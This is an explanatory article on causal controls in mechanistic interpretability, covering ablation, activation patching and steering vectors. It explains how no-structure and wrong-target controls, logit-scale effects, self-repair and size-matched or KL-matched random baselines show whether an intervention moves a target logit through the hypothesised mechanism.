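# Causal controls in interpretability: testing whether an intervention moves logits through the hypothesised mechanism

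## What an intervention on a model shows, and what a control must rule out

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network computes its outputs. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change something inside a language model while it processes a text and then look at how its predictions change. A causal control is a further measurement that checks whether the intervention changed the predictions in the way the researchers think it did. Controls are routine in biology and medicine, but interpretability has no settled practice for them yet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, lists missing baselines among the field's main weaknesses.

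### Logits, the residual stream and three interventions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, that the layers read from and add to. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and multilayer perceptrons transform what is already there. The vector after any layer is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the components have written so far. The model computes all its logits from the vector after the final layer. Activations are the numbers that components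 produce during a run. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the organisation of activations and transformations that together produce a particular behaviour.

Researchers intervene on activations in three main ways. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding one from another run. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), researchers save activations while the model reads "The Louvre is in", write some of them over the matching activations while it reads "The Colosseum is in", and watch the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to shift the output. They often compute it by subtracting the activations under one condition from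 those under a contrasting condition (*Negative Before Positive*, 2026).

### The inference that does not follow

All three methods rest on the reasonable expectation that if mechanism M produces the answer, changing M's state moves the target's logit. The converse does not follow, yet researchers conclude that M produces the answer when they observe that the logit moved.

The model computes every logit from the same summed vector, so almost any sizeable change to that vector moves almost every logit a little. A general push towards one token, a flatter output distribution or the transfer of broad prompt context can raise the target's score without involving M. A result supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false, and a raised logit is often just as likely either way.

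An intervention that changes a model's output has caused that change. However, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that a successful manipulation need not validate the proposed account of how the unmodified model works. Eftekharizadeh (2026) makes a similar point about patching in *What Would Falsify It?*: an activation from another run can change the output regardless of what it represents. The evidence for a particular variable is then only how much the patch's effect exceeds that of a matched intervention that does not carry that variable's identity.

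Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, reports a patching result that could have been mistaken for the transfer of addition without a control. The experiment tested attention heads that the Qwen model uses for sums with clock times. Ablating five of them cut the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats (units of natural logarithm), against at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's normal activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results suggest that the head handles the operation. Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats. But an activation from a control prompt that asked for subtraction, like the target prompt, raised it by 1.338 nats, which shows that the patch carried over broad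 prompt context.

The choice of prompts also limits what a positive result can mean. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching finds the activations that deal with the *difference* between the two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that handle the person, but will miss those that make the model answer with a country, since both prompts call for one.

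### A repeated word pair

A small example can show how the controls work. Given the prompt "vase lamp river coin vase", a model that continues repeated patterns predicts "lamp", because "lamp" followed "vase" the first time.

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave open models a list of 500 common words followed by a repeat of one word from the middle, and recorded the probability of each listed word coming next. Qwen, Gemma and the instruction-tuned version of Mistral gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated word in the list. Llama hardly showed this pattern, and the base version of Mistral mostly predicted the repeated word again. Bajaj and colleagues averaged the results over 5,000 random orderings of the list, because "sky" is likely to follow "blue" wherever the two words appear in it.

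Researchers have a good account of the mechanism, at least in small models. An early attention head writes information about the preceding token into each position, so the position of "lamp" holds information about "vase". At the second "vase", a later head, known as an induction head, uses that information to find the position of "lamp" and raises the logit of "lamp". Barez and colleagues trace this account to 2021 work on a two-layer transformer, and add that larger models follow the same principle in more complicated ways. When Bajaj and colleagues ablated the 100 heads that behaved most like induction heads, the preference for the word that followed the first occurrence shrank sharply in the models that had shown it. Ablating 100 other heads raised the probability of that word in every model but one.

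Suppose researchers double the output of the heads they believe do the look-up, and the logit of "lamp" rises by 1.4 compared with the same prompt without the intervention. This change in the target's logit is the lift. Whether a lift of 1.4 is evidence that the heads retrieve the word that followed "vase" depends on which other logits rose.

### The two controls

The **no-structure same-token control** repeats the intervention on a prompt that has the same tokens, including the target, but lacks the relation the mechanism is supposed to use. Swapping the first two words is enough here, and gives "lamp vase river coin vase". The prompt still contains "lamp" and ends in "vase", but "lamp" no longer follows "vase". If doubling the heads' output lifts "lamp" by 1.4 here as well, the lift does not depend on the pairing. The heads should now retrieve "river", so "river" would be a bad choice for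 the other words in the test.

The **wrong-target control** tests for effects that should not occur if the hypothesis is correct. Researchers can keep the intervention the same and measure the logit of a word it should not affect, such as "coin". They can also keep measuring the logit of "lamp" but intervene elsewhere, for instance on heads that have no part in the look-up.

Both names are descriptions, not established terms. Papers use other names, often for controls that only partly overlap with these. Quirke uses a "same-answer control", in which two prompts share an answer but call for different computations. Experiments that add a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything use "control questions", whose correct answers don't depend on the added concept. Barez and colleagues treat the underlying requirement as part of causal validity, which says a component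 should be necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it. Ablation and patching address necessity and sufficiency. The two controls address specificity, which is the easiest of the three to skip.

The specificity test is also the one that tends to fail. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) used a task very close to the running example: the small model GPT-2 read four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang picked the five heads whose removal hurt most on one half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats per head, against 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. But removing the same heads also hurt the model on simple arithmetic, by about two thirds as much, so the copying damage exceeded the arithmetic damage by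 only 0.139 nats. Random heads produced an excess at least that large often enough to leave the result inconclusive (p = 0.078), and in a larger rerun the excess fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The arithmetic task is not an ideal comparison, since GPT-2 got every sum wrong even when intact, and in a smaller relative, DistilGPT2, the heads did pass the specificity test. For GPT-2, though, the evidence supports the claim that these heads matter for copying but doesn't establish that copying is their specific function.

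*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports how often feature labels held up as causal claims. Features are components of a model's activations that an auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to pick out. Each feature was labelled with the next token most strongly associated with its activity. The experimenters then removed the features one at a time. For only 45% of the features they could evaluate, removal damaged prediction of the labelled token reliably more than prediction elsewhere. For matched control features, the figure was 0.5%. The labels were clearly informative, but more than half were wrong, or at least unsupported, as causal claims.

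### Four lifts and one contrast

Each control on its own leaves a gap. An intervention might favour "lamp" over "coin" in any prompt at all, perhaps because it happens to push towards household objects. Reading "coin" in the structured prompt would not reveal this. An intervention might also raise every word more strongly in the structured prompt than in the reordered one, and reading "lamp" alone in both prompts would not reveal that. The remedy is to measure both words in both prompts, which gives a two-by-two table of lifts. The quantity of interest is then a contrast of contrasts:

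(right minus wrong, structured) minus (right minus wrong, unstructured)

Subtracting within each bracket removes any effect the intervention has equally on both words. Subtracting the second bracket removes any advantage "lamp" has over "coin" when there is no pairing. The remainder is the part of the lift that requires both the right word and the right structure. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

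Here are invented results for two models, A and B.

| Model and prompt | Lift of "lamp" (right) | Lift of "coin" (wrong) | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, structured | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| A, unstructured | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| B, structured | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| B, unstructured | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The headline lift, which a paper without controls would report, is 1.4 for both models. For model A, the contrast of contrasts is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Doubling the heads' output raised the logits of both words in both prompts, so nearly all of the lift is a general increase. For model B, the contrast of contrasts is 1.4 − 0.0 = 1.4, so the whole lift depends on the pairing.

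Researchers should still publish all four lifts along with the contrast. Suppose that "lamp" does not move in either prompt, while "coin" falls by 1.4 in the structured prompt and does not change in the other. The contrast is again 1.4, although the intervention never raised the target. That may be an interesting finding about suppression, but it differs from finding that the intervention raises "lamp".

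### The logic of negative controls

Both controls are negative controls, tests in which the hypothesised cause cannot produce an effect, so any effect that appears must come from something else. Laboratory scientists have long used such tests, and *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) applied the idea to epidemiology. It distinguished negative-control outcomes, which the exposure under study cannot affect, from negative-control exposures, which cannot affect the outcome under study. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) illustrates both with air pollution and deaths. Pollution cannot cause deaths that happened before it, so yesterday's deaths are a negative-control outcome for today's pollution, and tomorrow's pollution is a negative-control exposure for today's deaths. An association in either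 case points to a flaw in the study.

The wrong-target control comes in the same two kinds. Measuring the logit for "coin" while doubling the look-up heads is a negative-control outcome, and measuring the logit for "lamp" while doubling unrelated heads is a negative-control exposure. The no-structure prompt doesn't fit either label neatly, because only the prompt changes while the intervention and the measured word stay the same. It is closer to what Hunter and colleagues describe as a placebo test on a different population where the treatment should have no effect.

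A language model can process the same prompt with and without an intervention, so researchers can observe the lift directly. Epidemiologists cannot observe an effect this way, because the same person cannot both breathe polluted air and avoid it on the same day. Using the same prompt also rules out the possibility that the intervention went to prompts that were different to begin with. But an intervention has several ingredients, and the lift alone does not show which of them caused it. Hunter and colleagues explain that comparing coffee with water measures the effect of everything in the cup besides the water, while comparing it with decaffeinated coffee isolates the effect of the caffeine. Measuring the lift only against a run without the intervention is like comparing coffee with water, and using the no-structure prompt as a control is like comparing it with decaffeinated coffee.

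The control must be exposed to the same distortions as the main measurement for the comparison to work. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) make this the second of two conditions, after the absence of a causal link, and hold that a variable that fails it cannot serve as a negative control in their framework. The condition matters when choosing a wrong target to serve as the control. "Coin" is a common noun in the prompt, so an intervention that favours nouns, or any word already in the context, would raise its logit along with that of "lamp". The logit of a rare word from outside the prompt might stay flat under the same intervention, which would reassure the researchers without good reason.

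Even a well-chosen control can mislead. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* (2023) warns that a null result may come from two biases that cancel out. In the running example, a general push might raise "coin" by 1.0 while an unrelated process lowers it by the same amount, so the table would show zero. A control can also show a nonzero effect because of a bias that doesn't affect the main measurement.

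## How a logit can move without the mechanism, and which output measure to use

A lift of 1.4 for "lamp" is a change in one logit, which the model computes from its final residual vector. Many changes to that vector raise the logit without the model looking up the word that followed "vase". Writing out the computation shows both this and which of these unwanted effects each output measure removes.

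### From the residual stream to a single logit

Let r be the residual stream at the last token position after the final layer. The model normalises this vector by dividing it by a scale S, which is proportional to its length. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector u_t for every token t in the vocabulary. The logit of token t is

ℓ_t = (r · u_t) / S

The dot product r · u_t is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The formula leaves out a constant for each token and includes the smaller steps of the normalisation (LayerNorm or the simpler RMSNorm) in the other terms.

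Suppose an intervention adds a vector v to r, so that the scale becomes S′. The logit then changes by exactly

Δℓ_t = (S/S′ − 1) ℓ_t + (v · u_t) / S′

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived this split for ablations, where v is a head's new output minus its old one. The first term rescales the logit that the token already had. The second is the direct effect, which depends on how far v points towards the token's unembedding vector. When v is small, the scale changes in proportion to the part of v that lies along r, and the first-order effect is

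Δℓ_t ≈ (v · u_t) / S − ℓ_t (v · r) / |r|²

Most interventions act at an earlier layer, so later components read a changed vector and write different outputs. The exact formula still holds if v stands for the total change in the final vector, later responses included. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, approximate the resulting logit changes with a Jacobian, a matrix of the sensitivity of each logit to each coordinate of the activation. They then follow those changes through the softmax. For a single token with probability p_t, their result reduces to

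Δp_t ≈ p_t (Δℓ_t − the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes)

Because of the factor p_t, an unlikely token gains almost no probability from a moderate lift. When Shafran and Geva steered four models at strengths that kept the text fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Random directions showed the same pattern, so extra probability on a word as plausible as "lamp" is weak evidence on its own.

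### Direct overlap with the target

If v points towards the unembedding vector of "lamp", it raises that logit in every prompt, with or without a repeated pair. This is the simplest way to move the logit without the mechanism, and probably the most common in steering experiments. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a 2026 paper, measured how much weight a steering direction gives to the target token when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. Across five models, that measure correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked for different concepts. A vector can therefore steer well largely because it already points towards the target token's unembedding vector.

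The effect of steering grows quickly with strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which steering at strength α multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM) before renormalisation, where M is a fixed number for each token. At high enough strength, the tokens with the largest M become the most probable whatever the prompt.

Direct overlap can also occur in vectors built for other purposes. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to reproduce the reasoning gains of reinforcement learning. In one Qwen model, several of the ten tokens that the last-layer vector promoted most were variants of "To". In a Llama model, vectors added to most of the earlier layers produced similar average shifts in the final residual stream. Getting the same lift from an intervention at another layer is therefore poor evidence that the intervention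 engaged a particular computation.

### A change of scale

The first term of the exact formula multiplies every logit by S/S′. Lengthening the final vector shrinks the logits towards zero and flattens the distribution, while shortening it sharpens the distribution. Even adding a meaningless vector tends to lengthen the final vector, because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to r. Adding a random vector half as long as r to the final residual stream makes the sum about 12% longer than r and shrinks every existing logit by about 11%.

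Ablation usually lowers the scale instead. When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one late head in Pythia-160M with its output on unrelated text, the scale fell on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. Zeroing the output lowered the scale on all of those tokens. Small changes in scale matter because logits are large. A ratio S/S′ of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit gap of 10 between two tokens.

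Models also use this route in ordinary processing. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied "entropy neurons", named after the measure of how spread out a distribution is. These neurons have large output weights but hardly affect any logit directly. About a dozen of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream have almost no influence on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those. This makes the residual vector longer, so the normalisation shrinks the components that do affect the logits. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average activation twice, once letting the scale change and once holding it fixed. Fixing the scale removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random ones.

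Their case study uses repeated text, the same task as "vase lamp river coin vase". GPT-2 Small read 100 tokens and then the same 100 again. Capping one entropy neuron at its average activation over the first 100 tokens cut the entropy of the predictions on the repeat by up to 70%. Disabling induction heads lowered that neuron's activation, so these heads influence the model's confidence as well as its choice of word. Doubling the heads' output could therefore change the logit of "lamp" through both confidence and word choice.

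Later work supports this account but also complicates it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without normalisation. In the medium-sized version, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons then had no effect. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B that align with dimensions to which the unembedding gives almost no weight. Some shifted entropy much more than a random baseline, while others did almost nothing. But *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating entropy neurons also changed whether models answered from the prompt or from memory, more often than ablating random neurons did. Rescaling alone cannot change which answer ranks highest, so these neurons presumably also have small direct effects, large enough to change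 the answer when the top candidates are close.

The two-by-two table of lifts does not correct for a change in logit scale. Suppose "lamp" leads "coin" by 6 logits in the structured prompt and the two are level in the reordered one. An intervention that multiplies every logit by 1.1 adds 0.6 to the lead in the first prompt and nothing in the second. The contrast of contrasts is then 0.6, even though the intervention carried no information about the pairing. Researchers can correct for this by recording S and S′ and subtracting the first term of the formula, or avoid it by holding the scale fixed during the intervention.

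Holding the scale fixed can give inaccurate estimates of what each head contributes in a normal run. Baroni and colleagues found that such estimates in GPT-2 Small differed from the true direct effects by 49% on average, and that the error disappeared once they removed the normalisation. Holding the scale fixed also doesn't prevent one kind of flattening, in which later layers shrink the differences between logits without changing the vector's length.

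### Common words and general damage

Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to its log frequency in text. In Pythia-410M, predictions were closer to word frequencies when the model was less confident. An intervention that only makes the model less certain may therefore favour common words. If "lamp" were ten times as frequent as "coin", a push of 0.2 per unit of natural-log frequency would raise the logit of "lamp" by 0.46 relative to that of "coin". But the direction is hard to predict. The neuron that Stolfo and colleagues examined most closely brought predictions nearer to word frequencies by suppressing common words, because the model had been over-predicting them.

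General damage is harder to recognise because it can reorder the tokens as well as flatten the distribution. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives a clear example. GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Several of its heads copy the right name, and on intact prompts their attention to it averaged 0.58. Zhang and Nanda then corrupted the second "John" in two ways. Replacing it with "Mary" reversed the two names' roles but left the heads working normally. Adding random noise to its embedding split the heads' attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

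The damage also distorted the patching results. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that direct the name-copying heads, the logit difference reached 1.04 after the name swap but only 0.49 after the noise. Under noise, one head that normally helps with the task appeared to hurt performance. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in similar words wherever possible, because this keeps the input close to the text the model was trained on.

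### Compensation by later layers

Later layers often counteract an intervention, so the final change in the logit can differ substantially from the change the researchers made. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated for part of the loss, and that late multilayer perceptrons lower the logit of the model's top token. Heimersheim and Nanda cite that work for a typical repair of about 70%. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3.

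Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no backup switches on at all. On their account, some components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and ablation merely releases that opposition. They tested this with true and false statements in four models, varying the strength λ of the signal that separates the two. At λ = 1 the model is untouched, at 0 the signal is gone, and at −1 it is reversed. The contribution E of a later component to the verdict followed a straight line

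E(λ) = own + γλ

for 68 of the 81 components they tested. In 52 of these the slope γ was negative, so the component pulled harder against the signal as the signal grew. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted results at intermediate ones, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. These fits favour a standing response over a backup that switches on at some threshold, at least on this task and within the normal range of activations.

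Compensation can shrink the lift from a genuine mechanism, so a small lift does not prove that the mechanism is unimportant. It can also create a lift. If the components that suppress "lamp" respond to an unrelated signal, removing that signal raises the logit for "lamp" even though the intervention added nothing that promotes it. An added vector may also activate dormant pathways, which play no part in an ordinary run.

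Estimates of how much of the repair comes from the change of scale vary widely. Rushing and Nanda put the scale effect at around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this as a rough indication because the ratios were noisy and they had to cap them. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to it. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), backup heads in GPT-2 Small kept 81% of their response when the experimenters froze the scale. These studies use different tasks and measure different quantities, so the figures don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that freezing the scale leaves most compensation in place.

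Repair also depends on model size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates it into three parts: heads that stop suppressing the answer, backup heads and normalisation. In the OPT family, the first part repaired less of a fixed initial loss as models grew, and in the 6.7-billion-parameter model it made the loss slightly worse. A correction worked out on a small model may therefore fail on a larger one.

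### Three logits

The choice of measure can change the apparent result of an intervention. In this example, three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the researchers want to raise the second token above the first. One intervention adds 1.5 to every logit, and another halves them all. The table shows the effects on the second token.

| Measure for the second token | Before | After adding 1.5 to all | After halving all |
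|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Logit minus the average logit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probability | −1.41 | −1.41 | −1.18 |
| Probability | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| Logit difference, second minus first | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Rank | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| Most likely answer | first token | first token | first token |

Adding 1.5 to every logit raises each raw logit but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The increase in a raw logit is therefore meaningless here.

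Halving the logits adds no information about which token is right, but it can look like partial success because the second token's probability rises from 0.245 to 0.307 and the first token's lead shrinks from 1 to 0.5. Patching studies often divide the change in the logit difference by the change needed to restore its value in the normal run. If the second token leads by 1 in the normal run, halving scores 0.25. Complete flattening would score 0.5, so a paper could report that a component "recovers half the behaviour" when the patch had only made the logits equal.

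Flattening multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, which preserves their order, so it can shrink the first token's lead towards zero but cannot reverse it. If an intervention puts the second token ahead, something other than flattening must have contributed, but that could still be direct overlap, word frequency or general damage.

### What each measure cancels and misses

The **raw logit** includes any shift common to all logits, even though such a shift doesn't change the output probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda call the measure somewhat unprincipled for this reason, but they find that it tends to work in practice and advise centring the logits on zero.

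**Demeaned logit.** Some later work centres logits explicitly. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) subtracts the average over the whole vocabulary from the target's logit before attributing it to features inside the model. This removes a constant shift but keeps any push that the target shares with only some other tokens, such as a push towards nouns. The demeaned logit also responds to flattening. In the three-token example, the second token stays at zero only because it starts exactly at the average. A plausible word in a real vocabulary usually starts far above the average, so flattening lowers its demeaned logit even when its probability rises. It is a useful warning sign when the two measures move in opposite directions.

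Log-probability and probability don't change when the same constant is added to every logit, but both can rise because other tokens' logits fell while the target's stayed the same. Log-probability also stops changing once the target is nearly certain. The effect of a logit change on probability depends on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

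The choice of output measure can change a study's conclusion. When Zhang and Nanda patched multilayer perceptrons in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the total effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the answer. In the name task, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 after corruption, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03, and one of two known harmful heads was missed. With a stronger corruption, the probability fell to 0.0005 and both heads were missed, while measuring logit difference still detected them.

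**Logit difference.** Subtracting the logit of a chosen alternative token cancels any change common to both tokens. In Zhang and Nanda's example, a head that raises the logits of all names equally would raise the logit of "Mary" but leave the difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged. Both guides recommend this measure above the others, and more recent work still uses it. For example, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares the logit difference with and without steering. The measure does not cancel a bias towards one of the two tokens, such as a preference for the letter A in a multiple-choice question.

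Heimersheim and Nanda warn that damage to the model can also inflate the logit difference. The corrupted prompt in a typical patching experiment makes the wrong answer very likely, so a patch that breaks the model lowers that answer's logit and improves the score. They advise checking each answer separately. Their comparison lists probability as safe from this false positive. That is true for severe damage, because a uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens gives each one almost no probability, but mild flattening raises the probability of any token whose logit is below the probability-weighted average. In the three-token example that average is 1.58, so the second token's probability rises.

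**Rank and the generated answer** don't change under a constant shift or pure flattening, provided the model always picks its most likely token. If it samples, the share of runs with a given answer follows that answer's probability and has the same faults as a measure. Both measures also miss any logit change too small to alter the rank or the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous measures for finding components, because many components usually contribute a little each, and a discrete measure may credit only the one that pushes the total past the threshold. They consider discrete measures a good fit for confirming a finished hypothesis.

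No single measure covers all the routes, but computing several takes little extra computation once the model has run. For "lamp" and "coin", a useful minimum is the demeaned logit of each word, the difference between the two logits, the probability of each word and the model's top answer, with and without the intervention. A result is more convincing if the demeaned logit of "lamp" rises, that of "coin" stays level, and "lamp" overtakes "coin".

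### Checking the rest of the vocabulary

Measuring two chosen tokens reveals little about the tens of thousands of others. In an early check of the wider effect, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) added a "weddings" vector to GPT-2 XL and recorded how the log-probabilities shifted across about 500,000 tokens of web text. The words that gained most were mainly about weddings, while those that lost most had no obvious theme and moved less. This is good evidence that the vector favours a topic, though direct overlap between the vector and wedding words would produce the same pattern.

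*Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du et al., 2024) builds a similar check into the search for an intervention. Its objective rewards interventions that can flip the model between a right and a wrong answer, and penalises those that change the output distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty is meant to enforce what the paper calls faithfulness, which requires tokens unrelated to the task to keep their probabilities. However, the formula covers the whole distribution, including the two answers, so it penalises a successful flip along with any side effects. Leaving out the answer pair and renormalising the remaining probabilities would isolate the side effects. Even then, a low score is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as another perturbation that changes the entropy or the KL divergence by the same amount.

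## Comparing the intervention with other perturbations of the same size

Doubling the output of the look-up heads changes the residual stream substantially. A size-matched control measures how far any change that large would move the logit of "lamp". Researchers apply a different perturbation of equal strength, measure the same logits, and count only the intervention's additional effect as evidence for the hypothesis. They have to decide which perturbation to use and what "equal strength" means, and either choice can reverse the result.

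### Removing random directions

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made early use of such a control in *Amnesic Probing*. They tested whether BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, uses grammatical information such as parts of speech. They trained linear classifiers to read the property from BERT's activations, deleted the directions the classifiers relied on, and repeated this until no classifier did better than guessing. For coarse parts of speech, this removed 264 directions. Deleting that many might harm the model whatever information they held, so they also deleted 264 random directions for comparison. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9% after the targeted deletion but only to 89.7% after the random one, which is good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. Classifiers could also read phrase boundaries from the activations, but deleting the directions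 for phrase boundaries did no more harm than deleting random ones.

The control failed for dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words. When the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, the procedure deleted 820 directions, more than BERT's 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell to 4.67% after both targeted and random deletion. Random deletion did so much damage that the comparison could not reveal an effect specific to the labels. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports a case where random deletion by the same method did more damage than targeted deletion, leaving accuracy at 9.2% compared with 17.0%. With mean projection, a gentler method, accuracy was 56.7% after random deletion and 44.6% after targeted deletion, compared with 57.0% for the intact model, so the comparison could again reveal a specific effect.

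A single random baseline can also mislead, because its result may depend on which directions were drawn. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) tested models on whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only a few random directions of their activations. Keeping three directions sometimes preserved the original accuracy and sometimes greatly reduced it.

### Random directions of equal length

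Researchers compare a steering vector with a random vector of the same length to test whether adding any vector of that length would have the same effect. They draw each coordinate of the random vector from a normal distribution, rescale the vector to the steering vector's length, and add it at the same layer and token positions.

Some interventions have a much larger effect than random perturbations of the same size. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered a small Qwen model from English to Chinese, and 99.4% of the characters it produced were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same length. In a small Llama model, though, random vectors caused some drift between languages in the late layers. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) also found that its random direction lowered the score for social events in generated stories, by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points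 at the two highest strengths. The tested direction still outperformed it by 23.7 and 33.9 points. Comparing only with the unsteered model would have given the wrong size for the effect.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, report a direction that was no better than random ones at changing a model's behaviour. They inserted an error into a model's written reasoning and made the model continue. Linear classifiers could use Gemma-2-9B's activations to predict whether it would follow the error, with accuracy well above chance. Jia and Mu then added the classifier's direction to the activations. Among cases where the model had followed the error, 90.9% still ended in a wrong answer at the highest positive strength, against 89.4% with a random direction. No strength or layer they tried changed the behaviour across 11,556 generations. Adding eight directions together changed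 14 of 57 such cases at the strongest setting, so the negative result applies only to the single direction.

An equal mix of the three types of case gives about 31% errors, whatever the strength or direction of the perturbation. An early summary of the same data seemed to show errors rising from 5.3% to 30.3%, but it pooled cases where the model almost never erred with cases where it almost always did.

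A direction can predict a behaviour well without controlling it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that in each model tested, the direction that best detected a concept was not the one that best steered it. Higher reward during training doesn't guarantee control either. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), an adapter trained by reinforcement learning increased its reward during training but then did no better than a random direction of the same size, though this test used only 12 new tasks.

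### Why equal length is not equal dose

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model's output by very different amounts. Turner and colleagues compared a steering vector for anger with a random vector of the same length. The random vector shifted the probabilities of output tokens more, but hardly affected the character of the text. Even vectors that point almost the same way can differ in their effects. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply a model's loss on a behaviour curves as the steering vector changes, and removed the most sharply curved components from their vectors. This typically shortened a vector by less than 3% and barely turned it, but cut the curvature along it by a median factor of four.

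Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, therefore match perturbations on off-target KL, the average change in the output distribution on unrelated prompts. For a small push of strength c along direction v, the off-target KL is approximately

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output distribution is to movement in each direction. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) interprets the estimated divergence as half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect it. The estimate is reliable only for small perturbations. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, raising only the second by 1 gives an estimate of 0.092 nats, while the exact divergence is 0.106.

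In a hypothetical example, vᵀFv is 0.05 for the tested vector and 0.002 for a random vector of the same length. At c = 2, the tested vector produces an off-target KL of 0.10 and the random vector 0.004. The random vector must be five times as long to produce the same off-target KL. A comparison at equal length would make the tested vector look special because of its larger KL.

Luo and colleagues also give the approximate change in a behaviour score s:

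Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

Here ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Once κ is equal for all vectors, the remaining difference is how well each one points towards a higher score relative to the disturbance it causes, which is what a specificity test is meant to measure.

### Matching on KL or entropy

Researchers match vectors on KL by choosing unrelated prompts, setting a target KL and searching for the strength at which each vector reaches it. They should do this for both the tested vector and the random ones, without looking at the behaviour they plan to measure. Luo and colleagues accepted values from 0.09 to 0.11 nats, averaged over 16 tokens. This control addresses the objection that the tested vector simply disrupts the model more than the random ones do.

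The match depends on which outputs count as unrelated. *FishBack* (2026) removes the tokens that belong to the steered concept, renormalises the remaining probabilities and measures how far they moved. This detects side effects on the steered prompt, which tests on other prompts would miss, but it does not detect damage elsewhere.

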